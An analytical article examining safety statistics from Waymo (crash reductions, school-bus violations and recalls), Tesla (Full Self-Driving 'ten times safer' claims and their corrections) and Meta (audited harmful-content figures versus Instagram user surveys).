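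Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would therefore look about 1.7 times as dangerous if its crashed-vehicle rate were compared with the national crash rate.

Anyone can download Waymo's mileage and a list of its crashes, match the list to the federal reports and repeat the calculation. The method has also passed peer review, most recently for a paper covering 56.7 million miles. But Waymo's researchers developed it, and outsiders depend on the company for the mileage.

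### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo publishes percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, so readers can calculate the underlying counts. If 55 fewer crashes is a 94.8% reduction, human drivers would have had 58 crashes and Waymo had three.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
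| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Three crashes is a small enough count that chance could easily have made it one or seven. The usual way to express this uncertainty is to treat the count as a Poisson variable, which describes rare, independent events. Waymo would have had three or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time if the true average over this distance were 8.77, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.62. Dividing both limits by 58 and subtracting the results from 1 gives a 95% interval for the reduction of 85% to 99%.

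For the data to March 2026, Waymo reported a 94% reduction in serious crashes, or 47 fewer. That implies three crashes where human drivers would have had 50, which gives an uncertainty interval of 82% to 99% for the reduction. Waymo had earlier reported a 92% reduction at about 170 million miles. The rise from 92% to 95% is well within the uncertainty, so it doesn't show that the cars improved. Waymo also describes the latest result as "20x fewer" serious crashes, but the true factor could be from about 7 to 94.

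Even the low end of the interval would be a large reduction. The number of serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo does not count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report. Two more would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

The figures for individual cities are weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have had about two. Human drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time by chance, so this result is almost no evidence that Waymo's cars are safer there.

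Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to give a separate figure for deaths. It mentions a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo presents this as a sign of potential, which is more careful than Cruise's talk of saving lives after one million miles.

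### The insurers' study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used a different method to check whether Waymo's cars crash less often. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It started with 1,692 federal crash records for all driverless-car companies from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents in car parks, those with a human driving and those that were not really crashes, which left 736 with usable descriptions.

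The researchers then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That rate is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75% for the reduction.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
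|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result is based on only two crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes, based on its own data.

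In San Francisco, the size of the benefit depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found that human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's figure for human drivers, which is weighted toward the streets its cars use, is more than five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap, although it explains all of the gap in Phoenix.

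San Francisco also accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes Waymo expects from human drivers. If Waymo had used the rate from Teoh and colleagues for that city, corrected for unreported crashes, the expected total would have been about 625, and Waymo's 183 crashes would still be 71% fewer. That rate is probably too harsh on Waymo, because its cars do drive in the denser parts of the region. Waymo therefore has fewer injury crashes than expected under either benchmark, but the exact percentage depends on which one is used.

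For injury crashes the study found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Some of that reduction comes from the fact that nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that the reduction is similar for airbag crashes, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside its car. The injury figure also leaves out seven crashes of unrecorded severity. If all seven had caused injuries, the reduction would have been about 72%.

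The study has other limits. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, although counting every "maybe" worked against Waymo. The researchers took the mileage from Waymo, and two of them had previously written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers. The data exclude freeways, end in 2024, and don't cover other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

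Teoh and colleagues also caution that crashing less often than humans does not make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo claims only to do better than that average, and the evidence supports this for injury crashes on city streets.

### The letter to the Austin schools

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. In Texas, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. In a report to the regulator, NHTSA, titled *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars had begun to break this rule.

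The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

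In the first case Waymo knows of, on 22 September in Atlanta, one of its cars came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of a school bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the investigation that the regulator opened on 17 October after a news report about the incident. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and on the 30th the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule.

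On 5 November Waymo wrote to the Austin school district. Two weeks later, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) said Waymo had reassured the district that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. By then the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo's letter. In one of those, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

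If the district's summary is accurate, the assurance was unwarranted. Waymo's report to the regulator shows the company began installing the fix on 5 November, the date of the letter, and finished on 17 November. When Waymo wrote to the district, it had no record of how the fix performed in driverless service, and some cars may still have been running the old software. The report says the fix had passed validation but does not describe the tests.

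Good evidence from Austin's streets would have taken months. By the rule of three, two weeks without a violation would have shown only that the rate was probably no higher than the old 1.5 a week. Waymo would have needed 20 school weeks without a violation to show that the rate had probably fallen to a tenth of that.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The company was more cautious in 2026 about problems around construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it could find and fix the causes, according to a recall report from NHTSA (2026).

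### The recall and the later violations

Some of the five violations after the letter may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, so they don't prove that the fix failed. Later violations are better evidence that it did. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin school officials cited at least three incidents after 17 November, and CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* mentions another on 1 December.

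On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school hours, had a fix, and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It now said only that the updates had "meaningfully improved" the cars' performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told NPR that the company would continue to analyse the cars' performance and make necessary fixes, Michigan Public reported.

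The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but did not give them any new software. It formally recorded a fix that Waymo had finished installing on 17 November, and the cars had already passed more school buses since then. Waymo's announcement also said its cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" (Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025)). That may well be true, but it doesn't measure how reliably the cars stop for school buses.

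On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus, this time because of human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident. The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt. Two days later the school district reported another incident, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs.

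The mistake on 12 January was different from the one in the recall report. The recalled software made cars drive on because it classified them as being in the way, whereas this car sent a request for help and received the wrong answer, so fixing the first fault could not have prevented the second. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry replaces the one from October 2025 and could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix was inadequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept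 the number of incidents confidential.

The fix did not end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the fleet has driven much more since then, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if the rate per mile dropped.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If so, it has gone roughly 20 weeks of school without one, which suggests that citations have fallen to about a tenth of their earlier rate. But Waymo is cited only if someone detects the violation. Koopman notes that Austin's buses have cameras for this purpose, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

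### Why a good crash record did not reveal the problem

Waymo's average mostly reflects common kinds of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. That difference accounts for nearly half of the 841 injury crashes the company says it avoided.

Illegally passing a school bus adds nothing to these figures unless the car hits someone, and Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, twenty passes would add an average of 0.02 crashes to a total of 183. The cars could therefore become much worse at stopping for school buses without any visible change in their crash rate.

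The best measure of this behaviour would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered one. The recall report does not give that number, so nobody outside the company can determine whether the cars are better or worse than people at obeying this law. Koopman roughly estimates that they may be ten times worse, and says Waymo considers them better.

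### Old miles and new software

Koopman also concludes that if the violations were new in autumn 2025, the cars had driven their earlier miles on different software, and those miles did not predict how the new software would behave around school buses. Waymo's recall report confirms that the fault appeared only with the August release. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July.

Waymo responds to the general objection on its safety page, saying it combines software versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group for firm conclusions. It adds that recent driving makes up most of the total, and that studies of automatic braking routinely combine systems from several manufacturers. Waymo says it relies on separate pre-release tests, rather than past mileage, to decide whether a new release is safe.

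For common crashes, the published figures support Waymo's position. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals leaves about 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for all its driving. Updated records may account for some of the difference, but Waymo's cars do not appear to crash more often with the newer software than with the old.

The same subtraction cannot show whether a release has introduced a fault in an unusual situation. Waymo's tests before release are meant to find such faults, but this one still reached the streets. The safety page describes how the company approves new software but does not include test results for each release.

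## Tesla: the claim that Full Self-Driving is ten times safer

Waymo's safety figures are for cars with nobody at the wheel, but Tesla has made an equally strong claim for a system that needs a driver. Full Self-Driving (FSD) can steer, brake, change lanes and turn at intersections on most roads, but the driver must watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake, so it is a driver-assistance system. Tesla also has an older, simpler system called Autopilot, which it intended for highways.

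In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales, according to a Reuters investigation published in May 2026. The board chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the figure at a shareholder meeting that November. At the same meeting Elon Musk, the chief executive, showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes", or about seven times safer. Musk also said that Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics and then let people text and drive "in the next month or two", but it had not done so six months later.

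On its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla promises "7x fewer major and minor collisions" and warns just below that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". Both statements could be true, since a well-supervised system may have few crashes. But Taneja had also compared the subscription to having "a personal chauffeur", who would need no supervision.

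### From ten times to three

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles for drivers using its "Autopilot technology", which then included FSD. According to Collision Repair Mag, Tesla compared this with one crash per 702,000 miles for the United States as a whole, a crash rate about nine times as high.

Reuters found that the two figures cover different kinds of crash. For its own cars, Tesla counted a crash only if an airbag or similar restraint deployed. For the national figure, it used a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Tesla says in its methodology that it counted every vehicle involved in those crashes. A car that its owner drove home afterward would therefore count against human drivers, even though the same damage to a Tesla would not count against FSD.

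The federal data also include whether airbags deployed. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, used this to repeat the comparison for Reuters. Counting only airbag crashes for both groups, he found that Teslas using the two systems travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle. Two other researchers checked the calculation and agreed.

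Tesla considers the tow-away sample the closest match because one alternative federal database consists mostly of crashes that only damaged property, and another covers only fatal crashes. That is a reasonable argument for using the sample, but it doesn't explain why Tesla counted every crash in it instead of only those in which airbags deployed.

In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures and began reporting highways separately from other roads. Both were improvements, because Autopilot's many highway miles had made the combined record look better. But Tesla kept the tow-away comparison. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that by November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions.

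The national figures for minor collisions and for each type of road are weaker still. Tesla had no directly comparable federal data for them, so it took the national rate for major collisions and split or scaled it using the proportions in its own fleet. The claim of seven times fewer minor collisions therefore rests on an estimated national rate rather than a national count.

### What is left of the threefold difference

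Benedetti told Reuters that the corrected figure did not mean FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws. One is that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8. Newer cars of almost every make have features such as automatic emergency braking, so they would do well in this comparison even without self-driving software.

Tesla's own figures for the year to February 2026, reproduced in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data*, show how much of the claimed advantage comes from factors other than FSD.

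| Driving in North America | Miles per major collision | Compared with the US average |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.30 million | 8.0 times |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.18 million | 3.3 times |
| Older Tesla driven by hand, without them | 0.86 million | 1.3 times |
| US average | 0.66 million | 1 |

By this method, a Tesla driven by hand already looks 3.3 times safer than the average vehicle. That factor includes the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes, and differences in cars, drivers and roads. FSD could account for at most the increase from 2.18 million to 5.30 million miles between crashes, a factor of 2.4. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, made the same comparison with the November 2025 highway figures and reduced a claimed factor of 5.9 to 1.8.

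Part of the remaining factor comes from where people use FSD. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence that the company prepared for European regulators, gives crashes and mileage by type of road for January to October 2025. Highways, which have far fewer crashes per mile, made up 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of miles driven by hand. The table below applies the crash rates of hand-driven Teslas with active safety features to FSD's mileage on each type of road.

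| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD | Expected at the hand-driven rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 257 | 45% fewer |
| Main through roads | 29 | 92 | 69% fewer |
| Busier town roads | 162 | 321 | 50% fewer |
| Local access roads | 49 | 82 | 40% fewer |
| All | 382 | 752 | 49% fewer |

Without this adjustment, Teslas using FSD go 2.5 times as far between major collisions as those driven by hand. The adjustment lowers the factor to about 2.0. With 382 crashes, chance alone could move that result by only about 10% either way.

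The sizes of the other distortions are unknown. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver switches FSD off ten seconds before a crash, Tesla counts it as a manual-driving crash, which makes FSD look safer and manual driving look more dangerous. Tesla says five seconds allows drivers time to notice a hazard and take control. NHTSA's longer window is meant to catch possible defects, so it also includes some crashes unrelated to FSD. Outsiders can't tell how many crashes fall between the two limits because Tesla keeps the underlying records secret.

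Tesla also relies on cars to report their own crashes, and a badly damaged car may not be able to. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it never received data. A few missing crashes would hardly affect a total of 382, but they could greatly change a death rate, and Tesla publishes no figure for deaths.

Drivers also choose when to use FSD. If they avoid it in bad weather or confusing traffic, those harder miles are counted as hand-driven. Suppose that one in five hand-driven miles is six times as dangerous as the rest, and that drivers never use FSD on such miles. Hand-driven Teslas would then crash twice as often per mile even if FSD had no effect. Real drivers are unlikely to divide their miles so neatly, so FSD may still have some benefit, but Tesla's data can't show how much. The cars may also differ, because the FSD figures in the dashboard come only from cars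 with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the hand-driven figures appear to come from the whole fleet with active safety features.

Only two of these flaws have a known size. The airbag mismatch inflated the claim about threefold, and the road mix inflates the comparison within Tesla's fleet by a factor of about 1.3. Most of the others probably favour FSD as well, so the threefold difference Benedetti found likely overstates the benefit.

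### What the driver contributes

Even a perfect comparison between Teslas with FSD on and off would measure the software and a supervising driver together, because a mile in which the driver prevents a crash counts as a safe mile with FSD.

Suppose the software alone would cause a major collision every 50,000 miles, and drivers prevent 99 out of every 100. Tesla would then record one collision every five million miles, close to what it reports. Software that crashed that rarely without supervision would produce the same figure. The statistic therefore can't support Musk's suggestion that drivers could safely start texting, because texting would reduce the supervision under which the record was achieved.

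Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla employees who had labelled video from the cars to train FSD. Some recalled drivers taking over at the last second because the software had not recognised pedestrians in crosswalks, and seven said they would not trust FSD to drive them. These accounts don't show how often FSD fails, because Reuters did not see the videos and the labellers, whose job was to review mistakes, would have seen an unusual number of them.

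### Tesla's defence and the claim it could have made

Tesla's main defence is that the comparison within its own fleet is the fairest, because the same equipment records both groups. It acknowledges limitations in the national average, but says the average merely reinforces a "clear and undeniable" safety benefit. Tesla is right that the comparison within its fleet is better, but that comparison gives a factor of 2.0 to 2.5, while its executives and product page advertised seven to ten.

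Tesla was more careful with regulators. The dashboard says Tesla cannot control for weather, time of day, traffic density or driving difficulty. It describes the results as "observational associations", not "causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

The "10x safer" claim was unwarranted when Taneja made it. The federal data Tesla was using already included airbag crashes, and Tesla had records of its own hand-driven cars. Tesla could have said that its cars had about half as many airbag crashes per mile with FSD on as when driven by hand on similar roads, and that some of the difference might come from when and where people used the system. That would still have been a good result for a driver-assistance product.

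### The same figures in Europe

European countries must approve a system like FSD before drivers can use it. Tesla applied to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, in late 2024. Kirkham and Mannes obtained the correspondence for Reuters and reported on it in *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators*. In November 2024 Tesla sent RDW a link to its safety report and wrote that "increased usage" of FSD "leads to safer roads". RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026. Soon afterward a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish regulators a presentation with the sevenfold claim.

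The presentation also said that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives. This figure assumes that a Tesla with FSD replaces every vehicle in the United States, including trucks and motorcycles, and that each one is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

RDW said it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reports that Vincent Karremans, the minister responsible, told parliament that the approval was not based on Tesla's statistics. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes what the authority used instead. Over more than 18 months, it carried out more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including over 1,000 test runs. It compared data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe to data from recent Teslas without the system. Its own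 experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

Tesla also says on its dashboard that RDW took part in a months-long check of the North American crash data. If so, RDW examined more detailed and more useful figures than those in Tesla's advertising. But RDW said that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, so even sound American results would be only indirect evidence of FSD's safety in Europe.

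The European driving showed how the system handled particular situations, but there was too little of it to establish a crash rate. For example, Tesla reports that FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and that none of the roughly 77 failures was "safety-critical". Tesla also reports 793,000 miles of test driving in eight countries without a collision caused by FSD. By the rule of three, that shows only that the rate was probably below 3.8 per million miles, a limit more than seven times the rate of major collisions for hand-driven Teslas in North America. The people at the wheel were also Tesla's own test drivers.

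In April RDW said that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it was describing the system as "at least as safe as" the others. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reported that the authority had published no data to support either statement and that Tesla had repeatedly pressed it to keep documents confidential. RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Norway's road authority, which has seen some of the Dutch evidence, told drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than they do in the data regulators are reviewing.

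Since the approval, Tesla has used a better baseline for Europe. It compares FSD with Teslas driven by hand, with their active safety features on, in the same countries and from the date each country approved the system, according to zecar. In September 2026 Tesla reported 12 collisions with FSD and 627 without it, and said a collision was 4.1 times less likely per kilometre with FSD, according to a Reuters report carried by Webull. This method removes most of the problem with older cars. It doesn't account for when drivers choose to use FSD, and with only 12 collisions the true factor could be from about 2.3 to 8.

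EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands in approving the system, but France has said it will not approve it in its current form, citing speeding and inadequate monitoring of drivers. Two meetings passed without a vote, and Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the next would be on 15 December. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make safety changes before any EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. In Europe, the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving rather than Full Self-Driving, as ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) notes.

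### Recall, verdict, ruling and investigations

The official record on Tesla's systems mostly concerns inattentive drivers, particular driving errors and marketing. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles. This led to a 2023 recall, in which Tesla updated the software to detect inattentive drivers better and warn them. NHTSA is still investigating whether that update was enough.

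In 2025 Tesla lost a lawsuit over a crash in Florida in which a car using Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. The verdict was for $243 million, and Tesla has appealed. Koopman notes that Tesla claimed in that case not to have a crash report that the car had sent, which is another reason to be cautious about Tesla's crash counts. Tesla has settled several similar cases on undisclosed terms.

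A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively. Tesla then avoided a 30-day suspension of manufacturing and sales in the state by dropping the Autopilot marketing, according to *Tesla’s FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions*. The ruling doesn't establish whether Tesla's crash statistics are accurate.

NHTSA has two further investigations into how FSD drives, neither of which has produced a finding. It opened one in October 2025 into dozens of cases in which cars ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic, and later gave Tesla until April 2026 to answer some of its questions. The other examines whether FSD can detect when fog or sun glare is blinding its cameras. It covers at least nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA moved that investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according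 to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* (2026).

Federal crash reports also can't show whether FSD is becoming safer or more dangerous. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, the highest monthly total so far. Four were fatal. But FSD's mileage in North America grew about 4.5 times between 2024 and 2025, so crashes per mile could have held steady or fallen even as the total reached a record. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in reports whose public versions omit key details.

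On 16 June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated the claims that FSD was seven or ten times safer. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), also asked whether NHTSA had obtained the data behind the claims, and why it let Tesla redact so much of its crash reports. They asked for answers by 6 July. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, according to *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (Kirkham, 2026). A few weeks earlier, NHTSA had referred Reuters's questions about Tesla's safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The commission declined to comment and had taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

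## Meta: audited figures on harmful content and what users reported

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was more open about its figures on harmful content than Tesla, which keeps the records behind its crash statistics secret. Meta had the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) examine its figures, and EY concluded in 2022 that Meta had calculated them properly. According to those figures, bullying made up 0.05% to 0.06% of what people viewed on Instagram in late 2021. Yet in an internal survey in the summer of 2021, roughly one in eight users aged 13 to 15 said that someone had bullied them on Instagram in the past week. Both figures may be right, because the first is a share of content views and the second is a share of young users.

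### How Instagram ranks posts and finds violations

A feed recommender chooses which posts to show, because there are far more than anyone could read. It typically gathers hundreds of candidates, both from accounts the user follows and from strangers. Learned models then estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or keep watching each post, and the software combines these estimates into a score.

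Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.15. A post with a 4% chance of each scores 0.24, so it appears higher in the feed. An insult that starts an argument can therefore outrank a pleasant photo. The user's reactions become training data for later predictions.

Account suggestions work similarly. A model learns from past follows and interactions which accounts attract the same people, and the software suggests accounts like those the user already spends time on. A girl who lingers over diet videos will get more of them even if they make her feel worse, unless the company also trains the software to factor in how they make her feel.

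Meta uses separate models to find posts that break its rules. Human reviewers label examples, and a model learns from these to estimate the chance that a new post breaks the rules. If the chance is high enough, the software can remove the post automatically. In less certain cases, it can send the post to a reviewer or show it to fewer people.

Bullying is hard to detect because it depends on context. Davis and Bhattacharyya, in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*, give the example of "hi slut", which may be a joke between close friends but abuse from anyone else. Violations are also rare, so most of a model's flags may be wrong unless Meta sets a high threshold for flagging, which lets more bullying through.

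Critics blame Meta's apps for harms that have different causes. The recommender may fill a teenager's feed with posts that make her feel ugly, or suggest her account to a predator. Design features such as endless scrolling, like counts and cosmetic filters may keep her on the app too long or encourage her to compare herself with others, whatever posts she sees. Moderation may fail to remove a threat that breaks Meta's rules. Evidence that Meta removes most threats would not show that its feed or notifications are harmless.

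### What Meta told the public

Meta's broadest assurances are hard to check because they include no measurements. In October 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly denied that the company put profit before safety. In 2026 the company said it was still "confident in our record of protecting teens online", according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

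The enforcement reports that Meta has published since 2018 are much more specific. Their main figure is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that went to rule-breaking content. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls*, the company estimates prevalence from a sample of views. At least two reviewers check each one against the rules, and a third settles disagreements. Counting views instead of posts makes sense, because a threat that a million people see can do more damage than one that nobody sees.

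Davis and Bhattacharyya published the first prevalence figures for bullying, covering the third quarter of 2021. They reported that it made up 0.14% to 0.15% of views on Facebook and 0.05% to 0.06% on Instagram. They wrote that prevalence over time "shows us how we are doing at reducing this problem".

They also disclosed that the figure includes only bullying that reviewers can recognise without further information, such as a report from the target. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still had this limit in 2026. The figures for late 2021 also combined users of all ages, so they couldn't be used to compare teenagers' safety with adults'. They included no separate category for unwanted sexual advances and no prevalence figure for child sexual exploitation.

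The reports also give a proactive rate, which is the share of the content Meta acted on that it found before any user reported it. Meta reported a rate of 82.1% for bullying content on Instagram in the last quarter of 2021, when it acted on 6.6 million pieces. The rate leaves out bullying that Meta missed, so it would still have been 82.1% if another 60 million bullying posts had gone unnoticed.

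The reports also contain evidence that Meta removed content by mistake. In the same quarter, Instagram acted on 5.5 million pieces of violent and graphic content and restored 2.5 million, though it may have removed some of those in earlier quarters.

### What EY checked

EY signed its opinion on 6 May 2022. It had examined Meta's internal controls for preparing the enforcement report, as they stood at the end of 2021, and how Meta calculated the figures for the last quarter of that year. It concluded that Meta's claims about both were fairly stated "in all material respects", an auditing phrase meaning that it found no errors large enough to matter.

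EY gave no opinion on Meta's rules, or on how well Meta had identified, labelled and acted on content that broke them. Meta calculates prevalence from its reviewers' labels, so mistakes in labelling change the result. If 0.1% of views are of bullying but reviewers fail to recognise it in half of those views, Meta will calculate a prevalence of 0.05%, and an auditor who checks only the calculation will find no error. EY also cautioned that other acceptable ways of measuring could produce materially different figures.

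EY's opinion is good evidence that Meta did not invent or miscalculate its numbers. But Meta chose what to measure, and EY tested the figures against Meta's own definitions. Such an audit can confirm that a figure is accurate even if it measures the wrong thing. Parents who want to know how likely a 14-year-old is to encounter bullying on Instagram learn very little from the share of all users' content views that included bullying, even if that share is accurate.

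### What Instagram's users reported

Arturo Béjar was an engineering director responsible for user safety at Facebook until 2015, and worked for Instagram as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. He and colleagues wanted the company to measure bad experiences as users defined them. Their work led to a survey called BEEF, after the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework.

Instagram surveyed about 240,000 users between 27 June and 8 July 2021. The results, Instagram (2024), became public as a court exhibit. The survey asked each person about five issues chosen at random from a list of 22. For each issue, people could say it had happened in the past seven days, had happened earlier, or had not happened. About half said they had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past seven days.

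| Age | At least one of five issues in the past week |
|---|---|
| 13–15 | 54.1% |
| 16–17 | 57.3% |
| 18–21 | 55.7% |
| 45 and over | 31.2% |
| All respondents | 51.6% |

These totals are a poor measure of harm. The 22 issues included unwanted sexual advances and threats of self-harm, but also app crashes, trouble posting a picture and too many ads. The totals also understate how many people had experienced any of the 22 issues, because each person answered questions about only five.

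The results for individual issues are more useful. On 5 October 2021 Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and other executives to warn of a "critical gap" between how the company approached harm and how people experienced it. The email gave three percentages for users aged 13 to 15, all of which were too high. Béjar explains in notes accompanying *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, a collection that a US senator's office published, that company researchers had supplied unadjusted figures. The percentages were shares of the users that age who had reported at least one bad experience, not of all users that age. Multiplying them by 54.1%, the share of the age group with at least one bad experience, roughly corrects them.

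| Experience in the past week, ages 13–15 | Béjar's email | Estimated share of all users that age |
|---|---|---|
| Target of bullying | 21.8% | 12% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |

Even the corrected figures are high for a single week. They also show problems that Meta's prevalence figures were unlikely to capture. Users of all ages who had received unwanted advances said that 68.6% of the advances came through direct messages and 93.8% came from strangers. Users can also feel worse after seeing other people's posts even when no one has broken a rule.

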